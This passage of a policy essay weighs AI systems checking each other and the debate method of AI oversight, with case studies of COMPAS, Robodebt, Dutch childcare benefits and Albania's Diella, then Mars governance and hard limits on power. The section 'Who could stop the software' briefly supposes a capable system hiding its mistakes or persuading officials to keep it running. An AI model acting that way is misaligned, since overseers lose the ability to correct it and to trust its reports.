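Rost examines a single AI authority but suggests that several systems with different goals might check one another. This would make people less dependent on one machine and perhaps less dominated. Constitutions already divide power in a similar way. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) explains that the American founders relied on friction between human officials with different views and incentives.

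AI systems could provide such a check only if they made different mistakes. Suppose five systems each miss one dangerous laboratory in ten. If their mistakes were independent, all five would miss only one dangerous laboratory in 100,000. But if they shared a blind spot that covered 2 percent of dangerous laboratories, all five would miss at least 2,000 in 100,000.

Engel and colleagues gave four leading language models three moral dilemmas. All four models were more willing than human participants to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other two dilemmas, one of which involved pushing someone off a bridge to stop the trolley, Anthropic's Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice one person to save five, while the other three models were quite willing. The models probably learned from similar data, but their developers had trained them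 further in different ways. A vote among the four models in the lever dilemma would have shown no disagreement, even though all of them differed from people.

If the systems disagree, someone still has to decide which is right. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. In a small trial, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59 percent of the time when it saw random pixels, and 89 percent when two debaters chose the pixels. But recognising a digit is much simpler than judging a public policy, and a debate helps only if the judge can follow the point that decides it.

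Disagreement between AI systems could be useful even when people cannot follow any of them. The thirty countries might run three systems from different developers, close a laboratory only when all three agreed, and send the other cases to a human court. This rule would leave more dangerous laboratories open than closing a laboratory whenever any one system recommended it, but it would also close fewer safe ones. Citizens could choose between the two rules without understanding the systems' reasoning, because the choice depends on how much they fear a pandemic and how much they value the research.

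## What has happened where governments let machines decide?

Governments already let software make or influence decisions about people, although none of it resembles the laboratory authority in Rost's example. Three of the four main cases below are in the past, and the software in them was far simpler than current AI. One program turned a defendant's record and answers into a score, and another did little more than divide by 26. The cases are useful mainly because they show how courts and officials reacted when something went wrong.

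| System | What it decided | Who was legally responsible | What went wrong | How long correction took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Wisconsin | How likely a defendant was to reoffend, as advice to a judge | The judge | The defendant could not examine the formula | Three years until a ruling, which allowed the score but required warnings |
| Robodebt, Australia | Who owed the government money, and how much | The government department that ran it | The calculation was inaccurate and unlawful | About four years |
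| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Which claims officials should check | The tax authority | The model used nationality, and officials punished small mistakes severely | Until 2019, for wrongful demands that began around 2005 |
| Diella, Albania | Apparently no contracts by November 2026 | The prime minister | Prosecutors are investigating the agency that built it | A constitutional challenge failed after about a year |

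### Sentencing scores in Wisconsin

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports that the judge cited a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that had rated Loomis a high risk. COMPAS compares a defendant with people who have similar records and circumstances, and its score describes how often such people reoffend. The company kept the formula secret, so Loomis could not check how it had weighed his answers.

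Loomis argued that using COMPAS scores in sentencing violated due process, the right to a fair legal procedure. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected his argument because the sentencing judge had independent reasons for the sentence. Judges could keep using the scores, but Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reports that the court required written warnings about their limitations. Wisconsin had not yet completed its own study of whether COMPAS worked there. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

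*Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the ruling failed to protect defendants' rights. The court's reasoning is awkward because there is little point in showing a judge a score that is lawful only when the judge would have reached the same sentence without it. If the score does affect the sentence, a warning that the formula is secret doesn't help the defendant dispute it.

In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica studied the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, 45 percent of black defendants had been rated medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that the ratings were about equally reliable for both groups, since roughly six in ten people with those ratings in each group did reoffend.

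Both sides were right about the numbers. Suppose 500 people reoffend in one group of 1,000 and 300 reoffend in another group of the same size. In each group, a program flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags go on to reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40 percent of those who do not reoffend. In the second it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17 percent of those who do not reoffend. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that an imperfect score cannot equalise all these measures when the groups reoffend at different rates. Someone has to choose which kind of unfairness to accept, and Wisconsin had largely left that choice to a company.

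COMPAS was also not very accurate. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave online volunteers short descriptions of 1,000 of the Florida defendants. The volunteers' pooled guesses were right 67 percent of the time, against 65 percent for COMPAS, and a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions did equally well. But the volunteers learned after each guess whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. When Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues removed this feedback in 2020, algorithms generally did better than people. So judges would not necessarily have made better predictions without the software, though their reasons are easier to challenge.

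### Robodebt in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used software to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. The software took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

Averaging annual income fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits. The software spreads her earnings evenly over the year, counts A$1,000 as income for each fortnight she was on benefits, and calculates that the government overpaid her. To disprove the debt, she has to find payslips that may be several years old. Automation also let the government send about 20,000 letters a week, when staff had previously handled about that many cases a year.

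According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the total demanded at about A$1.76 billion, from some 433,000 people. The settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

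Government lawyers had warned about the legal problem before the scheme began, and from 2017 an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled against income averaging. The government neither appealed these rulings nor changed its practice. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt but did not apply to anyone else's, so the software kept making the same mistake. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that several inquiries by oversight agencies did not stop the scheme either. It ended only after a case reached the Federal Court in 2019 and the government conceded that the debt was unlawful.

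The public inquiry's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Robodebt Royal Commission, July 2023), has a section on the checks that did not or could not stop the scheme, including lawyers, the tribunal and the ombudsman. The report made 57 recommendations. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), a sealed chapter recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution.

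### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checked their claims later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to estimate which claims were most likely to contain errors. Officials then examined those claims by hand, without knowing why the model had selected them. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant held Dutch nationality, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

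The worst harm came from a rule that people applied. If a parent received €10,000 in a year but could not prove that she had paid €300 of her own share of the costs, the tax authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. It also wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and refused them affordable repayment plans. The rule would have applied even if the model had been perfectly fair, though fewer foreign parents might have faced it.

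The national ombudsman called for compensation for a group of these families in August 2017. But the highest administrative court, which had upheld the strict rule for years, continued to do so until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed the courts and parliament as well as ministers and officials. The cabinet resigned the following month, although Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats in the March election.

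Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000. By 2025 around 70,000 had applied for compensation, and the government had recognised some 40,000 as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. Officials have had to review each application individually, so repairing the damage has taken years longer than stopping the practice.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a minister who would oversee public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025). Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, traces Diella to a chatbot that Albania's state technology agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

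President Bajram Begaj's decrees were more modest, making Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Even so, 39 opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant passages. According to JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), they argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure without authority, upset the separation of powers and avoided the constitutional rules for appointing ministers.

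The court rejected the request by a majority on October 8, 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports the court's view that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. In the full reasons, published in November, the judges described Diella as a program used to process procurement data, without legal capacity, and not as a minister. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) adds that two judges dissented because they considered the passages unconstitutional.

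The ruling makes it harder for Rama to blame Diella for a bad decision. But the court reached it partly by declining to review the decrees. It held that the decrees set no general rule, and that the members of parliament could not bring a dispute about powers that were not their own. The opposition therefore got a useful statement of principle but no full review of the arrangement. A company that loses a tender could presumably still challenge that decision under ordinary procurement law.

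By the government's count, the chatbot Diella had helped people obtain 36,600 documents through a public services website before its promotion. There is much less evidence of its promised work on tenders. In *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026), a news report from November 17, Rama was still describing that work as a plan. Diella would keep a virtual file on each business, so that companies need not collect documents for every bid, and AI would analyse risks and prepare paperwork. This might well save time, but it falls far short of deciding who wins a contract.

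Much of the rest has been publicity. Diella has appeared at a conference in Berlin and in a video launching the procurement reform. The actor Anila Bisha is suing the government over the use of her face and voice, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for ‘AI minister’* (2026). More seriously, the agency behind Diella is under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports. The people who choose the software's data and write its instructions can still be bribed.

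Rama now describes Diella more cautiously. He told the United Nations in September 2026 that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every decision affecting the public needs a named person who can be held accountable for it, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

### Other official roles for AI

Other governments have given AI systems formal positions. The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that an AI system would be an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave a system called SKAI a vote on its board. SKAI therefore has more formal power than Diella, but only one vote. Little is publicly known about whether SKAI or the Emirati system has changed a decision.

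An AI system without an official title can have more influence than one with a title. In 2025 a member of the US government's cost-cutting team used an AI model to mark contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs as "munchable", meaning officials might cancel them. ProPublica found that the program read only the first few pages of each contract and listed about 1,100 of them as worth $34 million each, when some were worth only thousands. The department said that staff reviewed the results before cancelling anything.

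Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began a six-state trial in January 2026 in which companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment. A clinician must confirm each refusal. But the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, so they profit from refusals. A patient who is wrongly refused may suffer long before an appeal succeeds.

### Do people accept AI decision-makers?

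Survey results differ widely, partly because the questions differ. In 2021 IE University in Spain surveyed 2,769 people in eleven countries about reducing the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an algorithm. About 51 percent of Europeans were in favour, as were 75 percent of Chinese respondents, but 69 percent of British respondents were against. The question combined two proposals, so someone who only wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes.

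The Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 how large a role AI should play in various activities. Sixty percent said it should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country. Pew did not offer respondents the attractive option of removing politicians, and it asked them four years after the earlier survey, in a different country, so the two results do not show that opinion has changed.

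In an experiment, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) gave each of 572 people in Germany one of several descriptions of how the European Union might set its budget. Participants considered decisions by AI alone less legitimate than decisions by politicians. When politicians and AI decided together, participants rated the process and its likely results about as highly as the existing arrangement, though they thought it gave citizens less of a say.

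Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) asked more than 6,000 Americans to judge the fairness of imagined court proceedings. They generally preferred a human judge. But an AI judge that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision seemed about as fair as a human judge who did neither. People seem to care about being heard and getting reasons, and Robodebt's letters largely failed to offer either.

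These findings don't establish that an AI system has a right to rule. The people surveyed were judging a description of a system, and most would never face its mistakes. Robodebt took money from about 1.5 percent of Australia's population, and it would have been unlawful even if nearly all other Australians had approved of it. Voters can help remove a government they regret supporting, but telling a pollster that an algorithm should sit in parliament gives people no way to withdraw their consent later.

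### Who could stop the software

In all the main cases, a human or a public body was legally responsible, so naming one is clearly not enough. Bovens divides accountability into giving an account, answering questions and facing consequences. Australians eventually got a detailed account of Robodebt, and officials answered questions at public hearings, but the consequences were slow and taxpayers paid the compensation. The Dutch cabinet's resignation was a heavier sanction, though voters soon returned its leading party to first place.

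In Australia, appeals helped the individuals who brought them but did not stop the scheme. A rule requiring the government either to suspend averaging after the first tribunal ruling in 2017 or to go promptly to a higher court might have ended the scheme two years sooner. Such a rule would have helped less in the Netherlands, because the highest court itself supported the government's practice. Loomis had a different problem, since no appeal gave him access to the formula.

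These cases are a poor guide to how often automated government fails, because inquiries and newspapers investigate scandals, while few people write about software that calculates pensions correctly. The harm may also have been worse than anyone discovered.

Applying them to much more capable systems is harder still. Simple arithmetic was enough to show that Robodebt's calculation was wrong, and nobody had to worry that the software might hide its mistakes or persuade officials to leave it running. A more capable system might avoid such crude errors but make others that no tribunal could recognise. It might also have warned the Australian government that averaging was unlawful, but this probably would not have helped, because the government's own lawyers had already said so.

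## Can one democracy govern more than one planet?

One democracy could probably include both Earth and Mars, as long as people on Mars ran most of their own affairs. A shared democracy would be of little use between planets of different stars, because messages would take years to arrive. These are inferences from law, physics and the history of remote places on Earth, since no one has yet been to another planet.

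### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

The main law in force is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Article II bans "national appropriation" of any part of space, including "by means of use or occupation" (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Outer Space Treaty*), so a country could not acquire a piece of Mars by building a town on it. Under Article VI, countries are responsible for what their companies do in space and must authorise and continually supervise them. Under Article VIII, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and its personnel, even on another planet.

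These rules suit temporary visits. A crew of six in an American habitat would live under American law and then go home. On the International Space Station, the partner countries already keep jurisdiction over the modules they registered and over their own nationals. Roughly 1,000 people spend the winter at research stations in Antarctica, mostly under the laws of their own countries. They have little need for a legislature of their own because they will soon leave.

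The treaty would be harder to apply to a permanent settlement. If settlers built a meeting hall from Martian rock, it is unclear which country would have jurisdiction over it, because nobody would have launched it from Earth. It is also unclear whether a child born there would count as any country's personnel. If the settlement's modules came from the United States, China and Luxembourg, people might pass through three legal systems in their daily routine.

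The Outer Space Treaty gives settlers no right to govern themselves, but it doesn't forbid them to elect a council. The council's decisions would hold only as long as the supervising countries tolerated them. Independence is even less certain, because lawyers could argue either that a Martian state would be an appropriation of the kind Article II bans or that people who govern the place where they live are not appropriating anything.

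### Starlink's "free planet"

SpaceX, the company that most openly plans to settle Mars, has Starlink customers agree in their contracts to "recognize Mars as a free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority. They also agree to resolve disputes there through "self-governing principles", to be established in good faith when Mars is settled. Universe Today's *One of the Terms of Service For Starlink* describes how users noticed the clause in October 2020.

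The clause was still in use in 2025. Starlink's terms for New Zealand apply that country's law to services on Earth and the Moon, but not to services on Mars. For Earth and the Moon, the 2020 terms applied California law, according to Space Australia's *Starlink User Agreement Requires You To Recognise Mars As A "Free Planet"*, and a version that the blogger disktnk quoted in 2025 applied Texas law.

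The clause is partly right. Ground Based Space Matters' *Is Mars a “Free Planet,” and May No Country Authorize Martian Activities?* points out that Mars is probably free in one sense, because Article II stops countries from claiming it. But countries still have authority over their own companies and spacecraft there. The space lawyer Salmeri (2020) argued that the treaty voids the clause, and Phaup, in a post for a University of Richmond law journal, argued that treaty obligations override it. They seem right, because a company and its customer cannot agree to release the United States from its duty to supervise the company.

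Even if the clause were valid, it would settle very little, because it covers only disputes about an internet service and does not specify who would write the self-governing principles. Under the same terms, Starlink may end a customer's service for its own convenience after giving notice. Unlike a customer in Wellington, a customer on Mars might have no other provider.

In 2026 SpaceX gave more detail about the size of the Mars settlement it wants than about how the settlement would be governed. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes an award of one billion shares to Elon Musk. To receive all of them, he must raise the company's market value to $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent colony of at least one million people on Mars. Neither condition concerns who would govern the colony. The board decides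 whether Musk has met the conditions, and his shares let him choose a majority of the board.

Fortune (2026) valued the award at $165 billion in June and noted that SpaceX gives no timetable for the colony. The prospectus also does not address property in space, according to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* (2026). The company warned investors that settlements on the Moon and Mars depend on unproven technology and may never be profitable, Reuters reported in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026).

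In 2018 Musk favoured direct democracy on Mars, with laws short enough for people to read. In 2016 he had suggested that a law might need 60 percent of the vote to pass but only 40 percent to repeal. This would help settlers get rid of bad laws, but in a settlement of 1,000 voters, 400 could also repeal a law that protected everyone else's access to air. Direct democracy on Mars would therefore still need institutions that protect rights from voters.

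### What the delay changes

Radio signals travel at the speed of light. Mars is about 55 million kilometres from Earth at its closest and 400 million at its farthest, so a message takes between 3 and 22 minutes each way. A message to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, would take more than four years.

| | Mars at its closest | Mars at its farthest | Proxima Centauri |
|---|---|---|---|
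| One-way message | 3 minutes | 22 minutes | 4.2 years |
| Answer to a question | 6 minutes | 45 minutes | 8.5 years |
| Ten questions, each depending on the last answer | 1 hour | 7.5 hours | 85 years |

The signal delay between Earth and Mars would not be a problem for voting. Countries often take hours or days to count votes, so another 22 minutes would make no difference. In 1997 the American astronaut David Wolf voted from the Russian space station Mir, using a procedure that Texas had just introduced for astronauts.

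Most lawmaking would still be possible too. Members of a joint parliament could send each other recorded speeches and written amendments, and even when the planets are farthest apart, they could exchange about ten rounds of messages in a working day. The Sun would disrupt signals for about two weeks every 26 months, when it comes between the planets, unless a relay satellite carried messages around it.

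A live debate between Earth and Mars would not work, because nobody could interrupt a minister who was avoiding a question. The informal bargaining that often produces a compromise would also be very slow. A lawyer on Earth could ask a witness on Mars only about ten questions a day, so trials would have to take place on Mars. A court on Earth could hear appeals from written records. Judges in London still hear final appeals from Jamaica.

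Enforcement would be much slower than communication. Spacecraft leave for Mars around the time Earth overtakes it, about every 26 months, because the journey then takes the least fuel. Suppose the head of a settlement loses an election and refuses to leave office just after one of these launch windows has closed. People on Earth would know within 22 minutes, but their next ship would leave about 26 months later and take roughly seven months to arrive. The head of the settlement would have about 33 months to prepare and might control the only landing site.

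News of the first fighting in the American Revolution took almost six weeks to reach London in 1775, and British troops could cross the Atlantic in two or three months. A government on Earth would learn about a rebellion on Mars far sooner than Britain did, but its troops would take much longer to arrive. More powerful rockets might reduce the wait. The government could also threaten to withhold supplies, but withholding them would hurt the people it wanted to protect.

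Even voting would fail between stars. If settlers near Proxima Centauri voted in an election on Earth, their ballots would arrive after a president elected to a four-year term had left office. If Earth passed a harmful law for them, it would take 4.2 years to reach them. Their complaint and the repeal would each take another 4.2 years, so they would live under the law for at least 8.5 years. Voters on Earth might well correct a mistake only after it had done most of its damage.

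Goldstein and Salib imagine keeping some unity across such distances through many levels of federation, with weaker rules at the larger levels. Some planets would mostly govern themselves, while large regions of space would share only the constitutional rules needed for peaceful relations. This is compatible with the physics as long as each planet has its own courts to apply the shared rules. At the higher levels, the federation would be closer to a treaty than to a democracy, because voters could not remove anyone in time to matter.

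### A thousand settlers and billions of voters

Mars is close enough to Earth for a joint democracy to be possible, so someone would have to decide who belongs to it. This boundary problem is unusually clear in the case of Martian independence, because if both planets voted on it, Earth's much larger population would decide the result.

Suppose 1,000 adults live on Mars and five billion voters live on Earth. No world parliament exists, but if one had 700 seats of equal size, each would represent about seven million voters. The settlers would be entitled to about one seven-thousandth of a seat, and even a million settlers, the number in Musk's award, would be entitled to about one-seventh.

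Giving a vote to everyone a decision affects would not help the settlers much. Some decisions on Mars, such as whether spacecraft return with dangerous material, affect people on Earth, but those people do not depend on the settlement's air. Miller prefers to give a vote to the people who are subject to a law, which favours local voting on local rules. But this works only after someone has decided where the law applies, which the Outer Space Treaty leaves open.

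There are three main ways to arrange the vote.

| Arrangement | Who decides about the settlement's air | Who decides about returning spacecraft | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint franchise | Voters on both planets | Voters on both planets | Settlers always lose if Earth disagrees |
| Federation | Settlers | A joint body | The planets may disagree about which matters are local |
| Independence | Settlers | Each planet, or both by treaty | Settlers may still depend on Earth for supplies |

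A joint franchise gives everyone an equal vote but gives the settlers almost no protection. They could vote unanimously for a spare oxygen plant and still lose to taxpayers who would rather spend the money on Earth. This arrangement would be less unfair if the settlers all belonged to one country that let them run local affairs, though its other citizens would still have the final say.

Federation would solve this by giving the settlers sole control of matters such as air, housing and working conditions. Decisions shared with Earth are harder. Some federations give small members extra weight. In the US Senate, for example, Wyoming and California have two seats each, though California has more than 60 times as many people. If Earth and Mars had equal numbers of seats, one settler's vote would count as much as five million votes on Earth. Very few people on Earth would accept that. The settlers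 would do better to ask for a veto over decisions that mainly concern Mars than for equal power over everything.

Greenland is perhaps the closest existing model. It has about 57,000 people, elects two of the 179 members of Denmark's parliament and runs most of its domestic affairs, while Denmark remains responsible for defence. A 2009 law recognises Greenlanders as a people and allows them to become independent if they decide to and the Danish parliament consents. A Martian agreement could provide for a new vote on independence once the settlement reached a certain size or could produce its own food.

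The settlers would also have to agree on which of them could vote. If 600 of the 1,000 were workers on fixed contracts, limiting the vote to permanent residents would let 400 people rule the rest. Dahl allowed a democracy to exclude people who are only passing through, but launch windows would usually keep even a temporary worker on Mars for more than a year. Denying those workers a vote on safety rules would be hard to justify, though the case for leaving long-term decisions to the people who will stay is stronger.

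### The case for a sovereign Mars

The astrobiologist Jacob Haqq-Misra thinks Mars should be independent from the start. In his 2022 book *Sovereign Mars*, he argues that settlers could develop new values and institutions if left alone, and that people on Earth might learn from the results. Under his proposal, settlers would give up citizenship of any country on Earth. They alone would decide how to use Martian land, and anything they brought with them would belong to Mars. Governments and companies on Earth could not interfere, though scientists on both planets could share knowledge.

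Tantum's *Democracy on Mars* is a related thought experiment about settlers designing a government from scratch, though Tantum concedes that true autonomy is "probably a bit of a stretch".

An independent settlement would be hard to fund. It would probably need expensive supplies for decades, and few companies or governments would pay for a place they could neither influence nor profit from. If they did keep paying, the settlers would be legally independent but would still depend on their suppliers' goodwill, which is domination in Pettit's sense. Independence would protect them much better once they could survive a missed delivery.

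Another drawback of non-interference is that it would protect a Martian dictator, as well as a free settlement, from intervention by Earth. Haqq-Misra's proposal therefore depends on the settlers being able to keep their own rulers in check.

### Whoever controls the air

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has long argued that this would be unusually difficult. Dictators on Earth can control food and water but not air. On Mars, machines would have to make the air, and whoever ran them could threaten to shut them off. People could not easily leave either, because they would need a spacesuit outside and the next ship home might be two years away.

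Cockell argues that even well-meaning officials would have good reason to watch people closely and discourage dissent, because one careless or angry person could damage a habitat and kill everyone inside. Settlers might accept this because the danger would be real, and over time they could lose the habit of questioning authority.

As remedies, he favours the familiar protections of a free society, such as a free press and courts that can restrain officials. He also thinks engineers should design settlements so that no single person or organisation controls the oxygen, an approach he calls "freedom engineering".

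Splitting oxygen production among independent plants could limit each operator's power over a settlement. An astronaut uses about 0.84 kilograms of oxygen a day, so 1,000 people need about 840 kilograms. If one plant supplies all of it, its manager can threaten everyone. If ten independently run plants can each make 15 percent of what the settlement needs, any seven can supply 105 percent, so someone would have to control at least four to cause a shortage. Household tanks would add some protection, since 25 kilograms would last one person about a month.

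This safety would require 50% more equipment, which a struggling settlement might be tempted to skip. Ten owners could also collude, or all depend on one power station. And the basic technology is at an early stage. NASA's MOXIE experiment made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere between 2021 and 2023, enough for one person for about three and a half hours.

*Democracy on Mars* assesses the danger differently, by comparing how much binding guidance the public gives a government with how important the government's decisions are. A government that manages the air makes more important decisions than one that only collects taxes and builds roads. By this measure, settlers would need more control over their government than citizens on Earth do to be equally well protected.

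The historical evidence is mixed on whether shared danger produces tyranny. In the 1880s the Pullman company built a town near Chicago and owned its workers' homes. When it cut wages in 1893 and 1894 without lowering rents, workers who complained risked losing both their jobs and their houses. The workers went on strike, and the federal government sent troops to end it. But in the medieval Netherlands, people who depended on the same dykes formed local boards to maintain them, and the Dutch still elect water boards today. The difference may be who owned what everyone needed. That supports Cockell's emphasis on spreading control of the oxygen and suggests that settlement risks tyranny but doesn't make it inevitable.

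### Deudney's case against settlement

The political scientist Daniel Deudney is more pessimistic. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he expects space settlements to be strongly hierarchical because habitats are enclosed, fragile and easy to monitor. He rejects the common hope that space will be a new frontier of freedom, because settlers could not escape their rulers by moving a few miles further on, as people on earlier frontiers often could.

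Deudney also expects settlement to endanger freedom on Earth. People who can steer an asteroid away from a planet can also steer one towards it, so independent settlements would give governments something new to fear. Governments might respond by concentrating military power, perhaps in the hands of whoever controlled the space around Earth. He concludes that people should give up large-scale settlement for the foreseeable future and use space mainly to protect Earth, for example through arms control and environmental monitoring.

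Deudney's argument about asteroids is stronger than his argument about hierarchy. Ten separate oxygen plants might make a habitat freer, but no similar design would remove the danger of moving large objects around the solar system. A federation could put such movements under joint control and let inspectors from both planets watch them. But someone would also have to enforce a ban on settlement against every country and company that wanted to go, which could require some of the concentrated power that Deudney fears.

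### First claims to space resources

Settlement could also change who holds power on Earth. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the philosopher William MacAskill warns that space resources may go to whoever seizes them first, an outcome he calls "seizers keepers". The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country or company that captured even a small part of that energy could outgrow all its rivals without attacking anyone. Since almost all resources lie outside the solar system, early claims there might shape the future for a very long time.

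The law does little to prevent this. MacAskill says it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the Outer Space Treaty. Since 2015, American law has let citizens own the resources they extract in space, but not the ground they extract them from. He suggests delaying large claims or requiring international approval for them. These restrictions might begin only when the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's, so they would not affect small projects now. He says he does not know how best to divide the resources.

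Goldstein and Salib think he worries too much about who gets there first. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners sell resources to people who can make better use of them, and an owner who holds out for too high a price encourages others to invent substitutes. If a company still becomes too powerful, a democracy can break it up. They argue that common ownership weakens the incentive to use resources well, and that dividing everything equally would mean any large project needed agreements with too many owners. They prefer medium-sized private claims, even if the first arrivals get them.

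MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse also doubt that trade would always correct a bad start. If two owners each want as many stars as possible and neither minds waiting, one can gain a star only if the other loses it. Goldstein and Salib reply that the owners could still gain by specialising. One might become better at propulsion and the other at computing, and trade could then help each use its own stars more efficiently.

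Trade may put resources to good use, but it does not necessarily spread political power. The US Supreme Court could order the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911 because the company's property and managers were within reach of American law. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, the United States would have similar authority over an American company on Mars. But if MacAskill is right about the energy available, that company might eventually become more powerful than the government supervising it, which makes Standard Oil a less reassuring example. Goldstein and Salib's answer works well while democracies are stronger than the largest claimant, so democracies have a reason to set limits before that changes.

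One compromise is to make early claims temporary. MacAskill favours this for decisions that people do not yet know how to make, and gives the example of Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began under interim agreements in 1964, started to renegotiate after five years and reached a permanent agreement four years later. A Martian mining claim could last for 20 years and then lapse unless an international body renewed it. That would give the miners time to earn back their investment, as many leases on Earth do. But if they refused to leave when the claim expired, anyone sent from Earth to remove them might have to wait up to 26 months for a launch window.

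## Could hard limits on power work?

A hard power limit is a fixed ceiling on what any person, firm, office or AI system may own, control or do, and the holder of the power cannot waive it. An example is a mining claim that ends after 20 years, however well the miners have used it. Ordinary regulation usually allows something on conditions, and officials judge whether a particular company has met them. A hard limit applies without that kind of judgment, as when the US Constitution bars every president from being elected to a third term.

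A fixed numerical limit makes violations easy to see, so citizens can object without expert help. It also rules out some choices they might reasonably want to make. If the two-term limit of 1951 had existed in 1940, American voters could not have elected Franklin Roosevelt to a third term.

Hard limits still need someone to enforce them. Mila Versteeg and colleagues found in 2020 that about a third of presidents who had reached their term limits since 2000 tried to stay longer. They often tried to amend or reinterpret the constitution and seldom ignored it openly. In 2016 Bolivian voters refused to let Evo Morales run again, but the constitutional court allowed it the following year.

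| Limit | What officials would measure | Who might enforce it | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on wealth | A person's assets | Tax authority | Give assets to a foundation and control the foundation |
| Break-up or separate ownership | Market share, or who owns what | Competition authority and courts | Minority stakes and long contracts |
| Ceiling on compute | Operations used in training | AI regulator | Better algorithms |
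| Equal compute for branches of government | Each branch's total | Congress | Use contractors' computers |
| Ban on a use | What a system does | Courts and inspectors | Secrecy |
| Time limit on emergency powers | Days | Legislature and courts | Repeated renewal |

### Ceilings on wealth

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns calls the view that nobody should be extremely rich "limitarianism". In *Limitarianism* (2024), she proposes that a country like the Netherlands aim for a society in which nobody has more than about €10 million. She also suggests an ethical limit of about €1 million, which people would apply to themselves.

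She argues that the money could meet other people's urgent needs. She also argues that great wealth undermines political equality, because rich people can fund campaigns, hire lobbyists, buy newspapers and threaten to move their investments. Stricter campaign-finance rules would deal with only some of this. If AI made everyone comfortable, that would greatly weaken the argument about urgent needs but not the one about political equality.

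A ceiling on wealth would restrict campaign spending. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave an AI super PAC more than twice what Robeyns would let anyone own. The ceiling would do less to limit control of companies. In 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI, the company he ran. A founder could also give all her shares to a foundation and keep control by appointing its board. Lawmakers who wanted to limit power would therefore also have to restrict voting rights and board appointments.

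Wealth is also difficult to measure. The tax authority can look up the price of listed shares but has to estimate the value of a private company. Owners can also move abroad. Twelve rich countries in the OECD had annual taxes on net wealth in 1990, and only four still did in 2017. Those taxes took a few percent at most, whereas a strict ceiling would take everything above the limit, giving people a much stronger reason to avoid it.

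If the government kept the surplus, it would gain much of the power that the rich had lost. The law could instead divide the money equally among citizens, or let owners give it away to many recipients they do not control.

### Break-ups and separate ownership

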